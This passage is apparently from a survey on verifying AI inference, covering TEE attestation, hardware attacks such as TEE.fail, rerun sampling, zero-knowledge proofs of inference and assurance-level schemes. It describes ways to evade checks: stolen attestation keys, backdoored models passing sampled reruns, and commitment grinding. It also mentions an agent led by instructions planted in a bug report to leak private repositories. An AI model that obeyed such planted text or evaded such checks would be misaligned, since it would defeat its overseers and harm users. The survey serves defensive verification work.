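Most of the runtime overhead comes from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU, and attestation adds little once the model is running. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system that adds an attestation layer to a confidential virtual machine, served Llama-3.1-8B on an Nvidia H200 as fast as the same machine without the layer. Confidential mode slowed inference compared with an ordinary set-up, but the slowdown shrank with larger batches and longer inputs.

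In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured how much confidential computing slows inference on a rented Google Cloud server with one H100. Throughput fell by about 15% for Mistral-7B at ten requests a second and by about 17% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B at five. (They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower, confidential figure.) The average wait for the first word rose by 22% and 28%, respectively. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point.

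Newer hardware loses much less performance when carefully tuned. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested Nvidia's B200 with Intel TDX for the company Confidential.ai. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With standard software settings, the loss was 30–40%. Training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%, because the GPUs exchange so much encrypted data.

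The gap between tuned and standard settings comes from how software submits work to the GPU. It sends the work in many small units, and in confidential mode each submission crosses an encrypted channel, which raised the time per submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test that submitted about 181 units for each step of text generation, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one unit, the slowdown fell to about 4%. They did not measure the time needed for attestation or for starting the virtual machine, which matters to a service that starts a new TEE for every customer.

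Smaller models can run without a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured overheads of roughly 4–10% for Llama2 on Intel processors with SGX or TDX.

### Who attests the attester?

The component that measures a system could itself be corrupt. If an operating system reports on its own state, a hacked one can falsely report that it is intact. A separate program could check the operating system, but that program could also be corrupt, as could any program added to check it.

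Thomas and colleagues respond by building up from hardware, and demonstrate the method on a computer that filters email between a restricted network and an open one. At start-up, the firmware measures the first program, which measures the boot loader, and the chain continues up to the kernel and its security policies. The TPM allows the evidence-signing key to be used only if its registers hold the approved values. The researchers changed each measured item in turn, and each time the key became unavailable, so the altered system couldn't sign any evidence.

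After start-up, an attestation manager checks the kernel's memory for signs of tampering and then checks the email programs. It checks the kernel first because a corrupt kernel can falsify any measurement of the programs running on it. To pass, an attacker would have to corrupt the kernel in the short gap between the two checks. Running the checks every 15 seconds reduced the number of emails processed by 1.3%, although these benchmarks used a software imitation of a TPM.

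The system still has a circular dependency, because the tool that checks the kernel gets its data from the kernel, and the kernel verifies the tool's file before running it. The researchers showed that a corrupt kernel can switch off this verification, which would let an attacker replace the tool with a dummy that always reports success. They therefore exclude attackers who tailor an attack to the attestation system from their threat model. They also sketch a fix, which they have not yet built, where the tool runs in a separate compartment of an SEV-SNP virtual machine and could read the kernel's memory directly.

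Even with that fix, nothing in the system measures the lowest layer, the firmware and the chip. Thomas and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with it. With layering, a verifier still has to trust something, but only a small component that the operator didn't make. If that component fails, it undermines everything above it.

### Attacks on the hardware root

Three attacks disclosed in autumn 2025 caused this kind of failure. In each, the attacker needed physical access to the server to attach a device between the processor and its memory. WireTap and Battering RAM affected servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key, while Battering RAM broke the protections of both SGX and SEV-SNP.

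TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, followed in October and extended the threat to servers with newer DDR5 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that the researchers extracted keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). This requirement is an obstacle for an intruder, but an operator already controls the kernel.

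An operator with a stolen attestation key can pass all three of the hospital's main checks. The operator can sign a report containing the approved measurement and the hospital's fresh nonce, and the certificates still lead to the manufacturer. The operator can also put any public key into the report, so RA-TLS no longer shows where a connection ends. The researchers also used extracted keys to undermine Nvidia's GPU attestation, which would let an operator run AI workloads without any TEE protection.

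AMD (2025) replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. SC Media reported that Intel doesn't plan any either. AMD's position is consistent with its published technical documents, but it excludes a threat many customers care about, since whoever runs a data centre can open the servers.

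For AI systems, the strength of a hardware report depends heavily on who owns the hardware. If a model provider rents servers from a large cloud company, it would probably need that company's help to carry out such an attack. If it runs its own data centre, it has physical access to the chip that produces the evidence for its claims. The report is then still good evidence that remote intruders and administrators who can't enter the building haven't tampered with the system, but much weaker evidence that the provider hasn't.

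Some attacks on a TEE don't threaten its attestation. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) analysed what an attacker can learn about real workloads in Intel TDX from timing signals in the processor's cache. Leaks of this kind endanger the hospital's patient notes, but they don't by themselves let anyone forge an attestation report. Duddu and colleagues make the same distinction for *Laminator*, whose claims can still be trusted if the model leaks but not if the attestation key does.

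The grant-evaluation design recommends using TEEs from several vendors for high-stakes decisions. This would help if a flaw affected only one vendor's chips, but the TEE.fail attack worked against both Intel and AMD chips.

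## Can a verifier check an AI's computation without trusting the hardware?

A verifier who doesn't want to depend on a chip's attestation key can rerun some of the computations and compare the results. Alternatively, the provider can supply a mathematical proof that it computed a reply correctly. Rerunning takes fairly little computing power, but the verifier needs access to the model. A proof works even if the weights are secret, but producing it takes far more computing power than generating the reply.

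### How many replies to rerun

Suppose a provider uses the wrong model for a fraction f of its replies, and a verifier reruns n replies picked at random. If the comparison itself never errs, each check misses the fraud with probability 1 − f. The chance of catching at least one false reply is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − f)^n
```

If one reply in ten is false, 22 checks catch the provider with 90% probability and 44 checks with 99%. If one in a hundred is false, it takes 459 checks to reach 99%. The number of checks needed is almost the same whether the provider answers a million requests or a billion. But sampling is a poor defence against rare, targeted fraud. If a provider falsifies one reply in a million, 10,000 checks have about a 1% chance of finding a false one.

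The same arithmetic limits the likely share of false replies when every check passes. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a framework for certifying AI agents that use tools, Zhou (2026) calculates that 50 clean checks put that share below 8.9% with 99% confidence, and 200 put it below 2.3%. This holds only if the checked requests resemble those customers send. A model altered to misbehave when a request contains a rare phrase could pass all 200 checks if none contained the phrase. Zhou trained such backdoors into three small models, and reruns still exposed about 99% of them, because the extra training had also changed the answers to ordinary prompts. An attacker who preserved those answers might evade detection more often.

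The provider also mustn't know in advance which replies the verifier will pick. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world and hashing everything that passes. An auditor could later pick any item, demand the original data and check it against the recorded hash.

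### Why the results may not match

An honest rerun can produce a different reply. A model's numbers are stored in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the two 4s are added first, the sum is 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds up thousands of numbers in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is processing.

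The differences are usually tiny. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and if two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one it writes. Every later token depends on that choice, so the two replies may have little in common from there on.

Zhou sent the same prompts repeatedly to nine models with random sampling turned off, and measured the share of character positions at which two replies agreed. The average was 98.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. Replies from different models agreed at 11.4% of positions, so this test barely distinguishes Kimi K2.5 from a substitute. The measure is strict, since one extra character near the start shifts everything after it. The requests also went through OpenRouter, which can send requests for an open model to different hosts, and this may explain some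 of the variation.

One remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable. Zhou cites EigenAI, a system that produced bit-identical results, but only on a fixed GPU architecture, so a verifier would need matching hardware.

A verifier can also compare the numbers inside the model, allowing for small differences. In TOPLOC, a method from 2025, the provider sends each reply with a short hash of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between its layers. Unlike an ordinary hash, this locality-sensitive hash stays similar when the input is similar. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and checks whether the activations are close enough. This is quicker than generating the reply, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel. In the developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical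 precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU.

A later method, DiFR, reruns the model with the provider's random seed. In the results Zhou cites, more than 98% of tokens then match the provider's, so a verifier can look for replies with too many mismatches.

These methods suit an auditor the provider has given access to. They don't help the customer of a closed model, who lacks the weights, the seed, and the full context, including any hidden prompt (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*).

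Even open weights are of little use to a customer whose computer can't run the model. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a server do most of the work. Running a language model mostly means multiplying large tables of weights by lists of numbers. The server does these multiplications, and the customer's computer checks the results and does the remaining steps. Checking a few random entries would probably miss one false entry among thousands, so the customer's computer applies an error-correcting code, which spreads a single error across many entries so that a few random checks are enough to catch it.

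The researchers tested the system on a version of Meta's Llama 4 with 400 billion parameters. A laptop without a separate graphics card generated and checked 7–15 tokens a second, and a desktop with a 16 GB graphics card 24–33. The method converts the model's numbers to integers, which changed Llama 4's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, by only 0.2%.

### How a zero-knowledge proof of a reply works

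A closed provider needs to convince customers without giving them the weights. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe the general aim as a certificate that a given output came from running a given program on a given input. For a language model, the procedure has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them.
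2. The model answers a request, and the provider keeps the intermediate values or recomputes them.
3. The provider expresses the computation as a very large set of equations and generates a proof that the committed weights, the request and the reply satisfy them all.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the reply.

Most proof systems of this kind can cover billions of multiplications with a short proof because they encode the values as polynomials, so an error in any value changes a polynomial at almost every point. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than one million points. If the verifier compares them at a random point out of 2^128, it will almost certainly detect the difference. The cryptography ensures that the provider fixes its polynomials before it learns the point.

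### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, in this case about 17 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements:

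| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Generating proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 |
| Sending a proof | About 19 MB for a 1,024-token request, plus a single 6.5 MB download of the commitment |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

The 110 tokens include the prompt. The main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, although checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to speed. A customer would also wait longer than the rate suggests. Merbaum and colleagues cite 58.8 seconds to prove a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt, so the higher rate presumably comes from proving several requests together.

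Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, took to process a prompt with the same model. At the heaviest load, it took about 94 times as much. The ratio would probably be lower for long replies, because generating a reply takes more GPU time per token than processing a prompt.

Proofs take so much GPU time that few providers would prove every reply, but they may not have to. If customers could demand proofs for one request in a hundred, choosing which only after the replies arrived, the extra GPU time would be roughly 70–95% of what the provider already spends reading prompts. The sampling formula would then apply, and 44 proofs would probably expose a provider that cheats on a tenth of its replies.

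Earlier systems were much slower. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds of GPU time. Its closest rival, the company Attestable, reports 53–77 tokens a second on a different model but hasn't published its code. FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain, whereas Attestable announced a 16,000-token window in August, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

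The integer arithmetic is a more basic limitation. FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that computes with integers and always picks the highest-scoring token, while commercial services normally use floating-point numbers and often choose tokens partly at random. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that the researchers scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, and none matched the integer model's top choice at every position. An honest provider would therefore fail to prove any of these replies under the strict rule, which requires every token to match.

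The provider could serve the integer version, and the proof would then cover exactly what the customer received. Or the verifier could accept tokens that score a little below the top choice. FlashProve has a setting for this, but it weakens the evidence, because text from another model could also fall within the limits.

FlashProve also hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time needed to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. The team wrote formal security proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. These cover a slow reference verifier but not the fast C++ one that people would use, although the two agreed on every test proof. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly. A customer who relies on FlashProve has to trust this software, or someone who has reviewed it, instead of a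 chipmaker.

### Proving only a sample of the computation

Sampling can also shorten the time it takes to prove that a single reply was computed correctly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to the computation's intermediate values in a Merkle tree, then reveals the values along randomly chosen paths through the computation. In tests on the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

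Song, an independent researcher, combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs to avoid the integer model. The provider serves the model with its usual floating-point software and records the values. Afterwards, it commits to the record and proves that randomly chosen blocks of the computation are correct to within rounding error. Each check starts from the block's recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer. The commitment also covers hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens.

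The sampling formula applies to the blocks too. If half of the computation is bad, ten samples would catch the provider 99.9% of the time. Song uses 105 in each of three pools because a hash of the provider's own commitment determines the samples, so the provider could secretly try different commitments until the samples missed the bad computation. With 105 samples, even 2^64 attempts would have about one chance in 2^41 of success.

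With the default thresholds, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and pass every time. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect every block. That may be a fair answer for this kind of fraud, but the defaults don't protect against someone who changes a single important word. Lowering the thresholds to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the computation needed for proving by about 6.6. The faster version of the system took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not yet proved that this version reveals nothing about the weights.

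### Proving that an action follows a policy

A customer may care more about whether an agent's action is allowed than about which model the agent used. Gabbay proposes writing the policy as a logical formula and translating it into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. "A equals B" becomes (A − B)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

Suppose that an agent may pay only the exact amount on an invoice, and only to supplier 17 or supplier 42. The translated policy is:

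```
(amount − invoice)² + (supplier − 17)² × (supplier − 42)²
```

If the agent pays a €400 invoice from supplier 42, both parts are 0 and the payment complies. If it pays €4,000 instead, the first part is 3,600², and the second part can't cancel it because squares are never negative.

The agent attaches a certificate that contains the proof and identifies the policy, compiler version, proposed action, public data, approved verification key and proof-system settings. The receiving system rejects any action whose proof fails. This check doesn't require trust in the agent or knowledge of how it works, and the proof can keep some of the data secret. Proving a short formula should also take far less computation than proving a whole model, but Gabbay has published no measurements and lists the compiler, benchmarks and independent review as work still to do.

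The proof shows that the supplied numbers satisfy the formula, but not that the invoice is genuine. Allen and colleagues describe the same limit for web data. Cryptography can show that a program fetched a weather report from a particular site, but not that the report is accurate.

### Certificates that name their method

In Zhou's framework, each agent's certificate specifies whether verification relies on hardware, reruns or proofs, and a log of the agent's interactions also records the method.

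| Declared method | What the verifier does | What the verifier still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Checks an attestation report | The chipmaker and the secrecy of the chip's key |
| Replay | Reruns recorded requests and compares the replies | Authentic inputs and a model that gives repeatable results |
| Proof | Checks a zero-knowledge proof | The proof system, its software and a genuine commitment |

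For replay, the certificate also states whether a rerun should match fully, statistically or not at all. An agent that doesn't promise any match drops one trust tier. The sender of each request signs a hash of the request, so a compromised agent can't later invent an input that would explain its output.

Zhou uses zero-knowledge proofs for two different jobs. A proof of the full computation takes about 120 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, in an earlier system called BAID. Zhou's own proof takes 0.17 seconds for a reply of about 1,000 characters, but it shows only that two hidden texts are similar enough. The verifier has to trust whoever did the rerun, because the proof doesn't show that the declared model wrote either text. A reader couldn't tell which kind of proof was used from a certificate that said only "zero-knowledge proof".

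### Does the evidence cover the system that is answering now?

A common objection to code certificates is that they describe a stored file, while the customer uses a running system. The provider can leave the certified file untouched and run something else. This is a good objection to a published hash or a source code audit.

A valid proof of inference under a strict matching rule covers one request and one reply. If the check succeeds, the reply is what the committed model gives for that request, whichever machine produced it. As Song puts it, the provider has shown that it holds a valid record of the computation, not which GPU did the work. A provider could write the reply with a cheaper model and try to construct the proof afterwards, but this would succeed only if the committed model gives the same reply, and the provider would have to run the committed model to get the record.

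The proof covers only one reply, and sometimes only part of it. FlashProve checks only the token positions selected for the proof, so the rest of the text could have been produced some other way. Each later reply needs its own proof or a real chance of being sampled for checking.

Ticong notes that the customer also has to learn which model the commitment belongs to from a party they trust, since a dishonest service could supply the commitment of a cheaper model. An outside evaluator could do this by publishing the commitment of the model it tested. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes checks on which version of a model is running as technically feasible and commercially useful. A matching commitment does not show that the model is safe.

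The objection has more force for agents. BAID ties an agent's identity to a commitment to its program, but an agent can discover new tools while running without changing its program. Zhou gives the example of an agent certified for writing and testing code that picks up a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its old certificate remains valid, and a proof that the program ran correctly would still succeed, even though the agent can now do things nobody approved.

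Zhou's certificates include a hash of the agent's complete list of tools. Before granting access, the verifier hashes the current list and refuses if the hashes differ. For open-source tools, the list contains a hash of the code. For closed tools, it contains only a hash of the public description, so the company running the tool can change the tool's behavior without invalidating the certificate.

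## What do the levels in current schemes mean?

Few customers want to study hardware reports and proofs for every AI system they use, so many schemes summarize the evidence as a level. A company could then write "level 2 or higher" into its contract with a supplier. But the schemes grade different things, such as the protection of a signing key, the integrity of a record, or the evidence that a particular program ran, so the same system can have a high level in one scheme and a low level in another.

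### How well the keys are protected

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, the design that gives AI agents their own login keys, has four levels:

| Level | Entry condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Software keys | A key stored in an ordinary file |
| AL1 | Keys in the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or only a cloud provider's identity for the program | A cloud service that logs in through its host |
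| AL2 | Keys in dedicated secure hardware, with the machine's other software not isolated | TPM 2.0, Apple's Secure Enclave, Android's StrongBox |
| AL3 | Keys in a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, with a measurement of the software that runs the agent | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, AWS Nitro, Arm CCA |

Hardware keys protect against a common kind of theft. In 2025, malicious versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, and used AI tools already installed there to help find them. The credentials were on disk, where any local program could read them. Malware like this could copy an AL0 key and use it from anywhere, but it couldn't copy an AL2 key.

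The lower levels depend only on where the key is kept, so an AL2 key gives the same assurance whatever agent software uses it. AL3 also depends on the software, because a cloud key service releases the key only if the environment's measurement matches the expected one. Someone who alters the software image therefore can't obtain the key.

Some actions get a lower level even on an AL3 machine. Many services accept only old-style access tokens, which work from any machine. The authenticator can obtain such a token without showing it to the model, but it records the action at AL1 or below. This seems right, because secure hardware can do little to protect a token that anyone who has it could use on another machine.

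The levels also don't limit what an agent may do with its keys. In another 2025 incident, someone planted instructions in a public bug report, and an agent that read them copied the contents of private repositories into a public one. The agent's token covered every repository its user could reach, and a hardware key with the same reach would have allowed the same leak. Ganesan sets limits separately, through a *mandate* in which a human approver signs a list of the services the agent may use and the actions it may take.

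Ganesan's threat model excludes physical attacks on the secure hardware, so an AL3 rating gives no assurance against an operator who can carry out an attack like TEE.fail. The threat model also excludes a compromised identity provider, the company system that decides which services an agent may log in to.

### How well the record is protected

Abak's AIREP grades individual records of what an AI system decided and did. It has three classes, and each includes the requirements of the one before:

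- AIREP-Core requires an accepted structure and a correct hash.
- AIREP-Authenticated requires a valid signature from a key that the verifier has accepted for that producer and that nobody has revoked.
- AIREP-Witnessed requires a recent signature on the chain head from a witness that the verifier accepts as independent.

The Core level offers no protection against forgery. Whether a record counts as Authenticated depends partly on who is checking it. If the company's auditor has the payment agent's key on file and a customer doesn't, the same record is Authenticated for the auditor but only Core for the customer.

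Even a Witnessed record can be a false report. The first version of AIREP called its upper classes Verified and Trusted, which could easily suggest that the reports in them were true. The new names are more modest and describe what somebody has done with the record.

A Verified record in the first version could rely on HMAC, a shared-secret method, so it is not equivalent to an Authenticated record in the second. The protocol forbids relabelling first-version records as second-version ones.

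None of the three classes depends on where the producer keeps its key. A producer can keep its key in an ordinary file, which would be AL0 in Ganesan's scheme, and still sign records that become Witnessed. A thief who copies that key can add false new records, but the witness prevents them from rewriting old ones.

### Who could still have altered it

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand. This is one of three scales they use to rate an audit's independence.

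| Grade | Evidence | Tampering that could go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent changes its account |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The operator, the host or the provider changes the logs |
| 2 | Signed records in a Merkle log, with tree heads that an outside party has witnessed | The provider invents a record before committing it to the log |
| 3 | Records that also come from attested hardware or, as the technology matures, verifiable inference | Somebody breaks the TEE or steals its attestation key |

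In one example, an agent compares invoices with purchase orders and flags suspicious ones. If an operator later deletes a flag from the log, an auditor can't detect the deletion from grade 1 evidence, but with grade 2 evidence the deletion makes the log's proofs fail.

Each grade detects everything the grade below it does, and something more. The scale is easier to interpret than Ganesan's because the criterion is the same at every step.

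A record can be safe from tampering and still be incomplete. A company that provides verification services graded its own records of 3,413 public web addresses. For 74 of them, its software had stopped reading at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hash of such a partial file is correct, and the company could sign it, have it witnessed and attest it, which would earn grade 3. But the record would be evidence only about the first eight megabytes. The same could happen with an AI agent if its logger stopped after the first thousand tool calls.

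Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require each important record to include a declaration of scope, separate from its grade. The declaration states whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the observer left out and why. They separate the two because even a record attested by hardware can be incomplete, and somebody can tamper with a complete one.

### Whether the agreed code ran

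*AGAPECert* (Palacios, Ault and colleagues, 2022) proposed levels for certifying goods in supply chains, mainly for food safety. A company usually fills in a form from its private records and sends it to the regulator. In AGAPECert, the company and the regulator instead agree on a program in advance, the company runs it on its own data, and the regulator sees only the result.

| Level | Entry condition | Example |
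|---|---|---|
| 1, owner-attested | The recipient trusts the data owner to run the agreed program | A company automates a report that uses a supplier's private data |
| 2, enclave-attested | Intel SGX attests that the agreed program ran | A regulator automates its checks on a company's data |
| 3, ordering-attested | As level 2, plus a shared ledger that proves the order of events | A buyer checks that a seller has enough certified stock left |

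Even at Level 1, the owner hashes and signs the data, the program and the result. In a legal dispute, an auditor can then rerun the program and check whether the data have changed since they were signed.

Level 3 adds evidence that separate transactions don't conflict. Suppose a seller has 100 tonnes of certified grain and promises the same 100 tonnes to two buyers. The agreed program could run correctly for both, giving each buyer a valid level 2 certificate. A ledger that records both sales in order exposes the second promise. The ledger must be *Byzantine fault tolerant*, meaning it keeps working even if some of the computers maintaining it fail or send false information. A blockchain is the usual example.

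At every level, the recipient relies on the owner's legal assurance that the data are correct, as with a paper form. An AI developer could exploit this by removing the failures from a set of test results before running an agreed scoring program on it.

A more serious weakness is that the enclave runs on the data owner's machine. Palacios and colleagues note that leaks from SGX are less worrying here, because the owner already has the data and the enclave only has to prove which program ran. But that proof depends on the attestation key. Since the WireTap attack of 2025, levels 2 and 3 therefore look weaker against a determined owner than they did in 2022.

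### TRACE and the older models

TRACE also produces evidence about execution, but the sample record that AgenTrust published in June 2026 contains no overall TRACE level, so a relying party has to judge the individual fields. A record from the gateway's software mode would rank lowest on any sensible scale because it has no hardware evidence. The June release supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100. A record from one of these is stronger, particularly if an outside verifier has checked the hardware report and a public log contains an entry for the record.

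The sample contains one level, `slsa_level: 2`, which grades only the software's build process. A program can have that level and still run on a machine with no TEE. Someone skimming the record could easily mistake the "2" for an overall grade.

Several older schemes made levels familiar, including SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Level 1 of its build track requires a record of how the software was built, level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign that record, and level 3 requires the service to be hardened against tampering. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has seven levels for how thoroughly an evaluator examined a product. A higher level doesn't mean the product has more security features, and the AI schemes likewise separate the strength of the evidence from the quality of the system. In 2017 the US standards agency NIST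 split its single scale for digital identity into three, for checking who a person is, for logging in, and for passing a login between organisations. Ganesan's levels resemble the login scale, whose top level also requires hardware protection for the key.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes version 0.2 of TRACE as a draft awaiting ratification in October. The paper also points out that a TRACE record isn't tied to the code change or software release that a session produced. A customer could have excellent evidence about a coding agent's session and still not know whether the software they received came from it. The paper proposes a signed statement that lists the hashes of the session logs and the identifier of the resulting code change.

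### Levels already in use: cameras and C2PA

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for Content Credentials, signed records of how someone made or edited a photo, video or other file. Its conformance programme already assigns assurance levels to consumer products. The programme covers "generator products", meaning anything that creates these records, including cameras, editing software and AI image generators.

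To join the C2PA conformance program, a developer must describe the product, the systems it relies on and its security architecture. The developer must also explain how the product generates and stores keys, and how it resists misconfiguration, abuse and attack. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the resulting level expresses confidence that the claims a product signs reflect its intended behaviour.

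The C2PA conformance program has two levels. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate seller SSL.com, describes level 1 as more flexible and level 2 as requiring stricter controls, including hardware-backed security. C2PA sets out the detailed conditions in two documents, one for products and one, the certificate policy, for the authorities that issue signing certificates.

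The issuing authority writes the assurance level into the certificate for the signing key, so software that checks a photo can read the level of the product that signed it.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports that Google's Pixel 10 phone became the first device to reach level 2, in September 2025. The rating belongs to the phone's Pixel Camera app. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) wrote for Google that a mobile app could then reach level 2 only on Android. An app's level therefore depends partly on the phone, so a developer could write equally careful apps for two kinds of phone and get level 2 for only one. DigiCert offers level 1 certificates for dedicated cameras and video devices.

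Google is also a certificate authority in this system. Google (2025) argues that authorities have an incentive to issue certificates only to genuine copies of apps from trusted developers, because bad actors would otherwise undermine the whole system. That's plausible, but the incentive is less reassuring when one company makes the phone, makes the app and issues the certificates. Common rules help somewhat, since any authority that meets the certificate policy can join C2PA's official trust list (C2PA, 2025).

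Until the end of 2025, a developer could buy a certificate from any authority and ask C2PA to add it to an interim list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*. A photo from that period can therefore have a valid signature from a product that nobody assessed for either level.

Even a level 2 rating applies only to the product that signs the photo. If someone points a level 2 phone at a screen showing a fabricated picture, the camera works as intended and signs a genuine photo of that picture.

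### Why level 2 in one scheme is not level 2 in another

| Scheme | What the levels grade | Who might cheat | What the top level still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Authenticator | Protection of an agent's keys and, at AL3, isolation of its code | The agent, malware on the same machine and, at AL3, anyone who alters the cloud image | An intact chip and an honest identity provider |
| AIREP | Origin and integrity of a record | Outsiders and, in the top class, a producer who rewrites old records | A truthful producer and an independent witness |
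| Evidence grades | Who could have altered a record without detection | The agent, then the operator, the host and the provider | A sound attestation key and an honest witness |
| AGAPECert | Evidence that agreed code ran and, at level 3, in what order | From level 2, the data owner | True input data and a secret attestation key |
| TRACE | No overall level in the sample record | The server's operator, if the record comes from a TEE | A secret attestation key, even for the strongest record |
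| C2PA | Security of a product that signs media | Anyone who tries to misuse the product or its key | A product that works as assessed, and a genuine scene |

Applying several schemes to one system shows how far they diverge. Suppose that the payment agent keeps its signing key in a TPM and signs a log that nobody outside the company has witnessed. The company could improve this by adding a witnessed transparency log, by moving the agent and its key into a TEE, or by doing both. If the verifier accepts the key and the regulator has approved the code, and if any TEE counts as equivalent to SGX, the schemes' conditions give these results:

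| Set-up | Agent Authenticator | AIREP | Evidence grade | AGAPECert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key in a TPM, signed log | AL2 | Authenticated | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus a witnessed log | AL2 | Witnessed | 2 | 1 |
| Agent and key in a TEE, signed log without a witness | AL3 | Authenticated | 1 | 2 |
| TEE and witnessed log | AL3 | Witnessed | 3 | 2 |

If the company adds only the witnessed log, its evidence grade rises to 2 and its AGAPECert level stays at 1. If it adds only the TEE, its AGAPECert level rises to 2 and its evidence grade stays at 1. Either improvement would meet a contract's requirement for "level 2" under one scheme but not the other.

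Both orders are valid. Ghanem and Al-Bander want to know who could have changed the record, so under their decision rule, hardware attestation doesn't count until the record is also in a witnessed log. Palacios and colleagues first ask whether the right program ran, so they put the enclave first. Even with both improvements, the agent stays at AGAPECert level 2, because a log with a single operator isn't a fault-tolerant shared ledger. Witnesses can detect that the operator has rewritten the log, but they can't keep the log running correctly.

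Schemes can number their levels in opposite directions. In *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, Tier 1 is the strongest tier for AI agents and requires anchored evidence of the agent's identity. Tier 2 relies on an organisation's assertion, and Tier 3 is for unregistered agents in development. Each agent gets a separate score between 0 and 1 for its behaviour, so a Tier 2 agent with no cryptographic verification can still score highly.

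In other schemes, a higher level mainly means that more parts of the system passed their tests. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* has levels for software that governs AI agents. Baseline covers two specifications, one for the policy engine and one for auditing. Standard adds four, including one for identity, and Advanced adds three more. Moving from Baseline to Standard therefore widens the range of tests but doesn't by itself strengthen the evidence about the policy engine.

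Converting between schemes would be difficult even if they graded the same thing, because levels only give an order. The step from 0 to 1 may be much larger or smaller than the step from 1 to 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that splitting one level of a scale into two changes the grades above it, even when the audit is the same. A buyer can avoid most of these problems by writing the conditions into the contract, such as a signing key in dedicated hardware and a log with an independent witness, and by giving the name and version of any scheme the contract cites.

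## How does a verifier decide which level a system has earned?

A verifier gives a level to a claim about a system, so one system can earn different levels for different claims. Take an invented example, a shop's AI agent that pays refunds. It has three parts:

- A model server, running in a measured TEE, reads complaints and requests refunds.
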